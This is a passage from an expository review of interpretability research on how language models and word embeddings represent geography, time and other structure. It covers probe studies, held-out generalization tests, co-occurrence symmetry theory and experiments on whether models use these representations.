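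The spelling of a name can also reveal its location. To measure how well spelling alone predicts location, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained ordinary predictors on counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in the same names, without any language model. These predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. For the world and the United States, the Llama-2 probes close 63 to 77 percent of the gap between these baselines and a perfect score, so spelling does not explain those results. It may well explain the results for New York, where many names contain a borough or a street number. There, the 7B and 13B models score below the spelling baseline, and the 70B model scores within its margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities, because the largest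 model made its greatest relative gain on New York.

The worldwide names have a similar weakness. About a quarter of them originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation of the word "Iowa" itself. But attention can still carry "Iowa" forward to the last token, so for these places the model needs to supply only the state's location and perhaps a little more.

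### Whether the map is in the model or in the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark also raise a more basic doubt about their own result. Suppose that the activations contain nothing but a separate marker for each country, where $z_c$ is 1 if the place lies in country $c$ and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could then predict latitude as

$$\hat y=\sum_c z_c\,\bar y_c$$

with $\bar y_c$ the average latitude of the training places in country $c$. Every place would land at the centre of its country and R² would be very high. Yet the model would contain no information about where the countries lie relative to one another. All of that would be in the weights of the probe, which had the true coordinates to learn from.

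To test for this, they trained probes on data that left out every place in one country, then tested the probes on those places. If the model had only a marker for Peru, a probe trained without Peru would have learned no useful weight for that marker and would be unable to locate Peruvian places.

They scored these tests by proximity error, because an error of 500 km matters much more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. The proximity error of a place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. If 71 of 1,000 places have predicted positions closer to the real Lima than Lima's own prediction is, the error for Lima is 0.071. The error is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for random ones. They held out one century at a time for the historical figures, and one state, borough, decade or year at a time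 for the other datasets. In a second set of tests, they held out a whole type of item, such as natural places. The results below are for the 70B model.

| Dataset | Country, century or other block in training | Same block held out | Type of item in training | Same type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| Places in the United States | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
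| Places in New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Holding out a country more than doubles the error but leaves it far below 0.5. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, a held-out country tended to lie in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this "weak evidence" that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe has only memorized how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of markers could produce the same pattern. If the activations mark Peru as South American and Andean as well as Peruvian, a probe trained on Bolivia and Ecuador will put Peru in roughly the right place.

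Holding out a century barely reduces a probe's accuracy, but that is an easy test. Every century except the first and last has neighbours on both sides, and the people in it share much with those who lived just before and after. Barenholtz held out one continent at a time with Llama-2-7B and got an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the mean. When the people were divided into five long periods instead of centuries, R² was 0.19. These tests are severe, since a probe trained without any American places must extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training range. Still, a model with one consistent set of coordinates for the whole globe should have done better.

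The tests with held-out types address a different worry, that the model might represent the latitude of cities and the latitude of lakes in unrelated ways. For places, the error rises only modestly, so cities and natural places seem to share most of their representation. The probes generalize worst to songs, films and books. They still mostly get the order of the dates right, so the main error seems to be that they shift all the dates for one kind of work by some number of years.

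Gurnee and Tegmark found another hint when they shrank the probe by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most, which cut the number of weights by a factor of a hundred or more. The smaller probe already ranked places and dates quite well, but a high R² required many more directions. They take this to mean that the order is prominent in the model and that the extra weights serve to convert it to degrees and years.

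The post by jacob_drori bears on the same question, although it makes no theoretical claim. Using the same places and a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, jacob_drori trained probes to predict each place's position on a globe in three dimensions. The average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles after jacob_drori removed about 7,000 places whose country the model could not name. No weighted sum of latitude and longitude gives positions on a globe, so a linear probe should recover the globe poorly if the model encoded only a flat map. Country markers would allow a probe to recover both the map and the globe, because it can attach any numbers to a marker.

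Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model most likely has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones, with bigger models adding more points. If so, the distinction between markers and a map is less sharp than it seems, because a fine enough mesh of overlapping markers works as a map for most purposes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) takes up their suggestion to look for the model's own coordinates. Its probe searches among flexible functions of place and date for those that Llama-2-7B's activations predict linearly, rather than assuming that latitude is the right target.

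Gurnee and Tegmark claim less for these findings than their critics sometimes imply. They write that such representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right" and are only ingredients of one. They found single neurons that respond to place or date, and changing one of these neurons altered the decade the model predicted for a song. They "conjecture, but do not show" that the representations underlie a broader model that serves "inference and prediction".

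### Structure computed from context

Static word vectors also contain information about places and dates, so the view that language models differ in kind depends on three broader claims. These are that the models compute new structure from the text they are given, that this structure generalizes beyond the associations in their training data, and that the models use it to make predictions.

The claim about context separates language models most clearly from static embeddings. No table of word vectors can contain the position of a cup in a scene that someone has just invented. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, defend the strong form of this claim. They gave a Llama-3.2 model short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations, and their linear probes recovered the relations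 almost perfectly. The relations also combined by vector addition, so that adding the average activation for "above" to the one for "right" gave approximately the activation for "diagonally above and to the right". They conclude that the model encodes a spatial world model. They also conclude that it uses this world model, because adding these directions to its activations changed its answers.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The geometry is neat only after the activations are reduced to three dimensions, where the angle between the predicted and actual directions averages about 6 degrees, compared with 67 in the full activations. The prompts also contain the words "above" and "left", so a probe can identify the relation by detecting which word occurred, and could probably do the same from an average of static word vectors. A more convincing test would use a relation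 that the text does not state, such as the position of the book relative to the table when the text gives only the position of each relative to the cup.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) sets a standard of this kind. It defines in-context world modelling as inferring a world from observations in the prompt and then performing a different task in that world. It also counts an internal representation only if it contributes causally to the model's predictions. The finding in its title, that a few worked examples lead models to use such representations, suggests that a model can have one without using it.

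### Generalization

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) argues that transformers do more than store the associations in their training data. When the researchers trained transformers on the links of a network of points, the vectors came to reflect the layout of the whole network, although the data contained only one link at a time. On the usual picture of memory in a neural network, each item would instead have an arbitrary vector, and the weights would record which items go together. The result is good evidence that training on local associations can yield global structure. It is not evidence that language models go further than word embeddings, though, because the paper connects the effect to Node2Vec, a shallow method that adapts word2vec to networks.

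Other experiments show that the structure a model learns depends on its tasks. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models from scratch on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 cities with known coordinates. Models trained on a single task developed differently shaped representations of the same cities, while models trained on several tasks developed similar ones, even when they had no task in common. This is what one would expect if the models were converging on the world the tasks describe. But when Park added new cities through further training, some of the tasks kept the model from fitting the new cities into its existing map, even though that map was coherent.

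The most direct test of this view on ordinary language models also gives it the least support. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, distinguish recalling a learned description of a location from producing a suitable description of a location in a region left out of training. They used Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Given coordinates and no further training, two of three recent open models produced descriptions less accurate than one drawn at random from the listings, and the third did only slightly better.

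Style may explain part of this failure, since the score measures similarity to real listings and even a random listing sounds like one. After training on the listings, models that received the coordinates as text were best at recalling the locations they had trained on. In the regions left out, models did better if they received the location as a continuous numerical code in which nearby places have similar values. So these models did generalize to some extent, but better when the researchers built the geometry into the input than when the models had to work it out from text.

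### Use in prediction

The most detailed recent case for use is *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which studies a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route consists of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", and the model learns to predict the next turn. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who built the model in 2024, found that 99 percent of its turns were legal. But when they drew a street map from the routes it generated, the map contained many impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the city's map.

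Beckmann and colleagues looked at the activations instead of the routes and reached the opposite conclusion. For 99.6 percent of the intersections, they could decode from the activations whether the taxi was at that intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position next to its destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, the model then made, in at least one scene, the turn that led from the new position to the destination. They also found that the activations encode the direction of the destination. When they removed this information, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

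The impossible streets turned out to come instead from overlapping representations, since the model packs thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions. When a route is already long but still far from its destination, which hardly ever happens in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signals for other intersections interfere with it. The model then acts as if the taxi were somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the model's tendency to make illegal turns. Poor behaviour therefore does not prove that a model lacks an accurate map.

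The taxi experiment also supports the claim about context. A static vector for "N" is the same at every corner, so the model has to compute the taxi's position from the sequence of turns. But every legal continuation of these sequences depends on where the taxi is, and ordinary prose rarely depends on location so strictly. Like earlier work on models trained on moves in the board game Othello, the experiment shows what a transformer can learn, and leaves open how much of this a model learns from ordinary text.

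Papers on language models in general differ in how strongly they support this view. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats the matter as settled and calls language models "canonical examples of implicit world models". *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) extends Gurnee and Tegmark's claim to the vectors that language models produce for whole texts, but its evidence is that dates and places can be recovered from those vectors, which a defender of continuity would grant. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that transformers can internalize coordinates and the states of games, but describes them as "often reactive rather than truly predictive" because they fail at reasoning over several steps.

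Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg were among those who first reported a world model in a network trained on Othello. Yet in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), they decline to call Gurnee and Tegmark's finding a learned world model without further work, because co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography. The structure may therefore have been in the data from the beginning.

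Evidence that a model uses a structure would not remove that objection, because the model could have taken the structure from its data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the shapes of these maps and timelines to regularities in text that affect word embeddings and language models alike, and also holds that language models use the shapes in their computations.

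## The view that both kinds of model inherit their geometry from text

A third view is that word embeddings and language models share some of their geometry because both learn from text. In text, the names of neighbouring months, years and places occur together more often than the names of distant ones. If this pattern is enough to produce a circle of months or a map of cities, any system that learns it well should end up with the same shapes, whatever its design. Finding the same shape in both kinds of model would then be poor evidence that a language model is just a bigger word embedding.

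The fullest version of this argument appears in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, which Dhruva Karkada and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They derived the shapes mathematically from counts of word pairs and compared these predictions with word embeddings and language models.

### From word pairs to vectors

The derivation starts from a table, $M^\star$, with one row and one column for every word. The entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

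$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is how often the two words occur near each other, and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would by chance. The entry is the excess over chance divided by the average of the two numbers. It closely approximates pointwise mutual information but stays between −2 and 2. In the earlier example, 20 windows contained both "Oslo" and "snow" where chance would give 2, so $M^\star$ is 18 divided by 11, or about 1.6. If no window contained both words, $M^\star$ would be −2, while the pointwise mutual information would be minus infinity.

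Karkada and others had shown in 2025 that training word2vec is approximately the same as searching for vectors whose dot products reproduce this table as closely as possible. The best solution comes from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a list of numbers, one for each word, with a special property: multiplying the table by the list gives back the same list times a constant. The constant is the eigenvalue, $\lambda$. If $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors in order of their eigenvalues, each scaled to length 1, the vector for word $i$ is

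$$w_i=\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d(i)\right)$$

Each eigenvector supplies one component of every word's vector. Components with larger eigenvalues vary more between words, and an embedding with $d$ dimensions keeps only the $d$ components with the largest eigenvalues. The eigenvectors therefore determine the geometry. Finding them takes a computer for most tables, but one can work them out by hand if the table's pattern is regular enough.

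The pattern that matters here is translation symmetry. January and March are two months apart, and so are June and August, so the two pairs should have about the same value of $M^\star$. More generally, the entry depends only on the interval between the two words:

$$M^\star_{ij}=C(|x_i-x_j|)$$

where $x_i$ is the position of word $i$ on the calendar or timeline, and $C$ is a function that falls as the interval grows. Karkada and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia. For both months and years, the entries followed an exponential decline closely, except where a month is paired with itself.

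### Four seasons on a circle

The four seasons are few enough to work out by hand. Suppose that $M^\star$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.3 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$M^\star=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.3&0.1&0.3\\0.3&1&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.3&1&0.3\\0.3&0.1&0.3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the list (1, 0, −1, 0) by the first row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the other rows give 0, −0.9 and 0. The result is 0.9 times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.7, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5.

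The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.7 gives every season the same number, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Centring, which means subtracting the average vector from each vector, removes it. The other three, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square roots of their eigenvalues, give these vectors:

| Season | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.67 | 0 | 0.35 |
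| Spring | 0 | 0.67 | −0.35 |
| Summer | −0.67 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.67 | −0.35 |

The first two components place the seasons in calendar order, evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of about 0.67. The third component raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle.

The circle comes from the symmetry of the table, and the particular numbers affect only the proportions of the shape. With 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites, the eigenvalues would be 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Two of them are still equal, so the seasons would still lie on a circle, with a radius of 0.63, and the saddle would be much flatter.

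### Months, years and maps

The same reasoning works for twelve months. The components are waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles in a year, and for an exponential decline with range $\sigma$ their amplitudes are approximately

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

where $k_n$ is the frequency of the wave. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes. A plot of the two strongest components therefore shows a circle, and a third component bends it into a saddle, which researchers call a "Pringle" after the crisp.

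Years do not wrap around, so their waves form an open curve instead of a closed circle. If co-occurrence declines slowly, the first component rises from the earliest year to the latest and the second peaks in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. The faster, weaker waves add ripples to the arch. Earlier researchers had seen such ripples in language models but had no explanation for them.

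Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from a 2023 copy of the English Wikipedia with 2.7 billion words, keeping the 25,000 most frequent words as their vocabulary. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that their co-occurrences depend on more than the interval between years. The kinks support the theory, because the geometry is distorted where the statistics are. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative amplitudes correctly but usually misses the overall scale, because it assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, while the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

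Maps are harder to derive because places are not evenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous American states, the researchers made an artificial table whose entries depended only on the distance between the states' centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors varied slowly across the map. The researchers found similar patterns in their word embeddings, in EmbeddingGemma (a model that produces one vector for a whole text) and in Gemma 2 2B (a Google language model with two billion parameters).

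The theory also explains why a linear probe can read off a date or a coordinate. The vectors contain only waves, but a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave makes the approximation more precise. Doubling the number of components should roughly halve the squared error on a timeline, while a map should need about four times as many components for the same reduction. The researchers confirmed the prediction for timelines with the word vectors of the years 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 of the years and testing them on 60 others.

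The waves may also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 needed only a few directions to rank places and dates but many more to reach a high R². Gurnee and Tegmark thought the extra weights convert the order to degrees and years. Another possibility is that the fast waves refine the rough position that the slow waves give.

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used short prompts such as "In the year 1776" and recorded the activation at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years a rippled curve, as the theory predicts. Two other patterns came from how the model splits text into tokens. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, and years that share their last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.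 They compare the theory with the models mainly in plots, so it is hard to say how closely the two agree.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on how often the months occur together by removing that information. They set every entry between two months in the co-occurrence table to zero, the value for words that co-occur only by chance. They describe this as deleting all sentences in which two months co-occur, though they edited the table rather than the text. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out May, which is also a verb), and their dot products came close to the removed values.

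The information survives in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". December and January have similar associations with many such words, and fitting those associations pulls their vectors close together. With 25,000 dimensions, the vectors could fit those associations and also reproduce the zeros between months, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions, they cannot fit everything exactly, and the few altered entries have little effect compared with the rest.

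The researchers made this precise with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without appearing in the counts. Here it is the time of year, $t$. Each seasonal word has a favourite time $t_i$, and its frequency rises and falls around that time:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr)$$

where $g$ is largest at zero. If words occur independently of each other once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

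$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl(1+K(t_i-t_j)\bigr)$$

The chance of seeing two words together now depends only on the interval between the times of year when each is used most. Translation symmetry, a necessary assumption in the first derivation, follows from the influence of seasons on what people write. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays the same. With enough seasonal words, deleting those entries hardly changes the vectors.

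A further experiment supports this account. The researchers built a tiny table from the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with zeros between the months, and its eigenvectors put the months in the right order. When they replaced the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen", the eigenvectors no longer put the months in order.

This result weakens the argument from compact coordinates that language models build something more than word embeddings do. A word embedding can also place December next to January when its data contain no instance of the two occurring together. Filling in missing pairs is therefore not enough to show that a language model differs in kind from a word embedding.

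The latent variable also makes it hard to treat text statistics and facts about the world as competing explanations. In this account, the months lie on a circle because of patterns in word counts, and those patterns exist because the year has seasons. Someone who thinks word2vec has knowledge of the world can accept this whole explanation.

### Analogies and family trees

Korchinski and colleagues had used the same strategy in 2025 to explain word arithmetic. They assumed that a word has a number of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, which they coded as +1 and −1. They also assumed that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor for each attribute, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If both values of each attribute are equally common, the sum is

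$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\delta+\sum_k\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}$$

where $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is word $i$'s value for attribute $k$, $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly the attribute affects co-occurrence, and $\delta$ is a constant. Each attribute supplies one eigenvector, so a word's vector is a list of its attributes, each multiplied by $\sqrt{\gamma_k}$. With royal first and female second, and leaving out the multipliers, "king" is (1, −1), "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (−1, 1). King minus man plus woman is (1, 1), which is "queen".

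The derivation also explains why methods that use logarithms do better at analogies. Without the logarithm, the table has extra eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, such as being both royal and female, and these make the analogy arithmetic less accurate as the embedding gains dimensions. The logarithmic version did better, as predicted, on a standard set of 19,544 analogies using co-occurrences from Wikipedia. Setting to zero the entries for all pairs that exemplify a relation, such as king and queen or man and woman, reduced accuracy only slightly.

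Real words are more complicated than this model assumes. "Bank" has several meanings with different attributes, and some attributes are nested in others, since only animals can be birds. Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the approach to nested categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They used WordNet, a database in which an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. In Wikipedia-style statistics, words that are close together in the WordNet tree co-occur more often than distant ones. Nava and Wyart proved that, under this pattern, the strongest eigenvectors should divide the tree from coarse to fine, first separating plants from animals and later birds from fish and flowers from trees.

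Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec embeddings and also in Gemma 2B. They conclude that the pattern can be explained without the function other researchers had proposed for it, which is that it would let a model replace a bird with a fish without changing the fact that it is an animal. But their evidence from Gemma comes from its unembeddings, the fixed vectors that the model uses at the end to score possible next tokens. These vectors form a table with one entry per token, so the test examined the part of the language model that most resembles a word embedding.

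### Chords and stars

Matthieu Wyart is an author of all three of these papers, so work by other researchers is a useful check. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) generalized the theory to other symmetries. The shifts that move every month by the same amount form a group, which is a set of changes that one can combine and undo. They proved that if a group of changes leaves $M^\star$ the same, the word vectors consist of basic patterns associated with that group. For shifts around a calendar, these patterns are waves. For rotations of a sphere, they are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on the sphere's surface.

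The first test of the theory treated the chords in Bach's 371 chorales as words. The relevant changes are transposition, which moves every chord up or down by the same amount, and inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. Giving chord pairs the same value whenever these changes turn one pair into another still captured 82 percent of the variation in the table for the 24 major and minor chords. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. In the strongest plane, the chords appeared in the order of the circle of fifths, which musicians use to show how keys are related.

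The second test concerned a map of the night sky that Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) reported in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. They found it in most of the open language models they examined, which had around 100 billion parameters. When the models were asked which objects are close to a given star or constellation, their activations encoded its position on the celestial sphere. In all but one model, the map predicted the positions of held-out objects significantly better than chance, with R² values as high as 0.65 to 0.85 and median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

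Storan and colleagues reanalysed those activations for 188 stars and constellations. Their theory predicts the sphere and finer patterns that vary twice as fast across the sky, and they found both. They then looked for the sphere in ordinary text. From 24 old astronomy books, they selected four guides to observing the stars. The four guides contain 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to analyse.

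The table below shows the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction. The researchers rotated the predictions to fit the actual vectors as well as possible, so even shuffled labels score above zero.

| Items | Source of the vectors | Agreement with theory | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Word embeddings from 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
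| Chords | Embeddings from Bach's chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords | ChordBERT, layer 3 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Stars and constellations | Embeddings from four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Stars and constellations | Mistral Large 2, layer 72 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The results for the two transformers are weaker tests of the theory than they look. The researchers calculated the prediction for Bach's chorales from the chord counts, but for ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, they estimated the prediction's free numbers from the model's own activations. They chose layer 3 because the symmetry was especially strong there. The score therefore shows that the activations have the expected symmetry, but not that chord counts in the training data produced it. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, they chose the layer where a linear probe decoded positions best. They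 also searched for the best three-dimensional slice of its four strongest components, whereas for the book embeddings they just used the three strongest.

The small size of the books could explain their lower score. In simulations of larger collections with the same statistics, the agreement reached Mistral's level at 32 to 64 times as much text. A large language model could easily have been trained on that much writing about the stars. If so, the model's sharper sphere comes from more data, as defenders of continuity would expect.

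However, the researchers chose the four books because objects that are close in the sky tend to co-occur in them, so some agreement was guaranteed. In the 17 million words from Wikipedia, the correlation between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky was only 0.01, partly because star names such as Peacock and Mimosa usually mean something else in general text. A language model trains on general text as well as star guides, and it still represents the sphere. It may find the pattern because it can tell from context when Peacock is a star, which a static embedding can't do. But the Wikipedia sample mentions the objects fewer than 800 times, so a static embedding trained on much more text might also find the pattern.

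The language models also differed from one another. The table gives the layer from which positions were easiest to decode, the share of variation in similarity between objects explained by their angular distance, and how well the three strongest components match the sphere, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Layer | Similarity explained by angle | Match with the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 90 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
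| Mistral Large 2 | 72 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 56 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

Storan and colleagues count five of the seven as clear cases, Mixtral as borderline and GPT-OSS-120B as an outlier. GPT-OSS-120B has about as many parameters as Mistral Large 2, so size alone does not explain the difference. Its training text may contain less about the sky, or its design or training may have led it to store the same facts differently. Even in the best model, angular distance explains less than 60 percent of the variation in similarity.

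### From static vectors to a working transformer

The proofs apply to models that must reproduce a table of word pairs using dot products. A transformer could instead store associations in its weights and give words arbitrary vectors. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, no obvious feature of architecture, optimization or supervision accounts for the geometric arrangement that transformers learn. The theory of word embeddings therefore describes geometry that transformers also have, but does not yet prove why they have it. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that applying their theorems to activations depends on an empirical premise.

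Such shapes may also have sources other than word pairs. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) notes that research has traditionally linked semantic geometry to co-occurrence, and investigates when this geometry emerges in next-token prediction independently of co-occurrence.

Even if co-occurrence explains the shapes in both kinds of model, language models may still add something, and Karkada and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They cite evidence that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complicated patterns. To them, this suggests that the models learn "contextualized representations and computational circuits atop coarse low-order statistics of natural language". The word-pair statistics would then remain visible in the activations even after the model has learned to do much more.

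In a word embedding, the vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because "may" is usually a verb. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the main components. Storan and colleagues kept only the 16 percent of occurrences with a number or another month beside them, which raised their agreement score from 0.90 to 0.96. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own also stays off the circle in every layer, but in the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades as the text passes through the layers. The model uses context to resolve an ambiguity that the researchers had to handle by hand in the word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues list this among the things their theory does not explain.

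In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) argue that co-occurrence alone cannot account for a language model's geometry, because every layer reshapes it. They measured the average attention each token in the vocabulary gives to each other token across a large body of text. Then, starting from a model's input embeddings, they calculated how activations would change if its layers always used these averages. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, the calculation reproduced how each token's average activation changes from layer to layer. A version that used co-occurrence counts instead of average attention was less accurate.

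This weakens the third view less than it may seem to, because Adler and colleagues also found that average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence. They think this helps explain why co-occurrence seems to shape the geometry so much. Their experiments on training are a bigger problem for the claim that language models add nothing. They took three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and replaced the attention in each with its averages. Early in training, this barely affected how well the models predicted text. It began to make predictions worse around the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same text, and the effect then grew. Adler and colleagues therefore divide a representation into a part that reflects the average over many texts and a part that the current context supplies. Word-pair statistics can explain much of the first part,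 but they don't record the content of any particular text.

A shared origin also leaves open whether and how a model uses the shape. In word2vec, no later stage of the system works with the circle of months, whereas in a language model, later layers receive the activations and can calculate with them, for example to find the month five months after November. Karkada and colleagues therefore treat the origin of the geometry and its use as separate but related research subjects. A shape inherited from text may go unused, like tense in the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained, or a model may come to depend on it, and the table of co-occurrences would be the same in either case.

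## What would make the difference one of kind

People can accept every probe result described so far and still disagree about whether language models contain anything new, because they may mean different things by "new". Li and colleagues noticed the same problem with the term "world model" and recall heated conversations in which "it's not clear what people are actually arguing about". A structure inside a language model could be new, compared with word embeddings, in at least five ways. It could contain information that word embeddings lack, or arrange the same information in a different shape. It could change with the input text. The model could use it, whereas a table of word vectors only stores its contents. Or it could stay accurate where word associations are misleading or missing. A structure can be new in one of these ways and not in the others, so each needs its own test.

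### New information

Taken strictly, a language model never adds information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes this point with the data-processing inequality:

$$I(Y;f(X))\le I(Y;X)$$

Here $I(Y;X)$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing the text $X$ reduces uncertainty about the property $Y$, and $f$ is any calculation on the text. On this measure, the string "Oslo" alone contains Oslo's latitude, because only one latitude corresponds to it. A random vector assigned only to Oslo also contains it. A fixed vector loses information only when several things share it, as George Washington and the US capital share the vector for "Washington".

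It is therefore more useful to ask what a probe of limited power can extract for new items. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this relative to a baseline. Applied here, the method trains one probe on the static vectors alone and another on the static vectors joined end to end with the activations. If the first reaches an R² of 0.60 and the second 0.85, the activations add 0.25. Scoring the static vectors and the activations separately can mislead, because both could reach 0.60 while capturing different parts of the variation.

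The altitude of villages, for example, would be new information if it could be recovered from a language model's activations but never from static word vectors, however long the vectors or large their training text. It would count against novelty if the gap kept narrowing as the static vectors and their training text grew. Nobody can test every size, so the evidence is always a trend, such as the drop in the errors of GloVe's maps as its training text grew.

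In a related test, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple readout can find it in the network's input, because data often contain more information than they seem to. Suppose that a network receives the position of a pendulum at successive moments, and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in the network's activations. The difference between two successive positions already gives the approximate speed, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network has discovered anything about motion. The mathematician Floris Takens proved a more general result, that for a system with $n$ variables, $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the shape of the whole system's behaviour.

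### New format

A system that stores a marker for each country can support the same predictions of latitude as one that stores coordinates. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the geometry of the representations as well as the accuracy of the predictions. Tehenan and colleagues compare linear probes with nonlinear ones, since a large gap in accuracy would mean that the information is stored in a nonlinear form. They also consider whether "above" and "below" point in opposite directions, as they should if the model has a vertical axis rather than just a separate label for each relation.

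A nonlinear probe alone reveals little about format, because it can succeed on many formats. Chu and colleagues used one on the models they had trained on Airbnb listings. In most settings, the error in the predicted coordinates fell substantially towards the later layers and was lowest near the last. The probe can't show whether those layers collected more information from earlier tokens or rearranged the information into a form that is easier to read.

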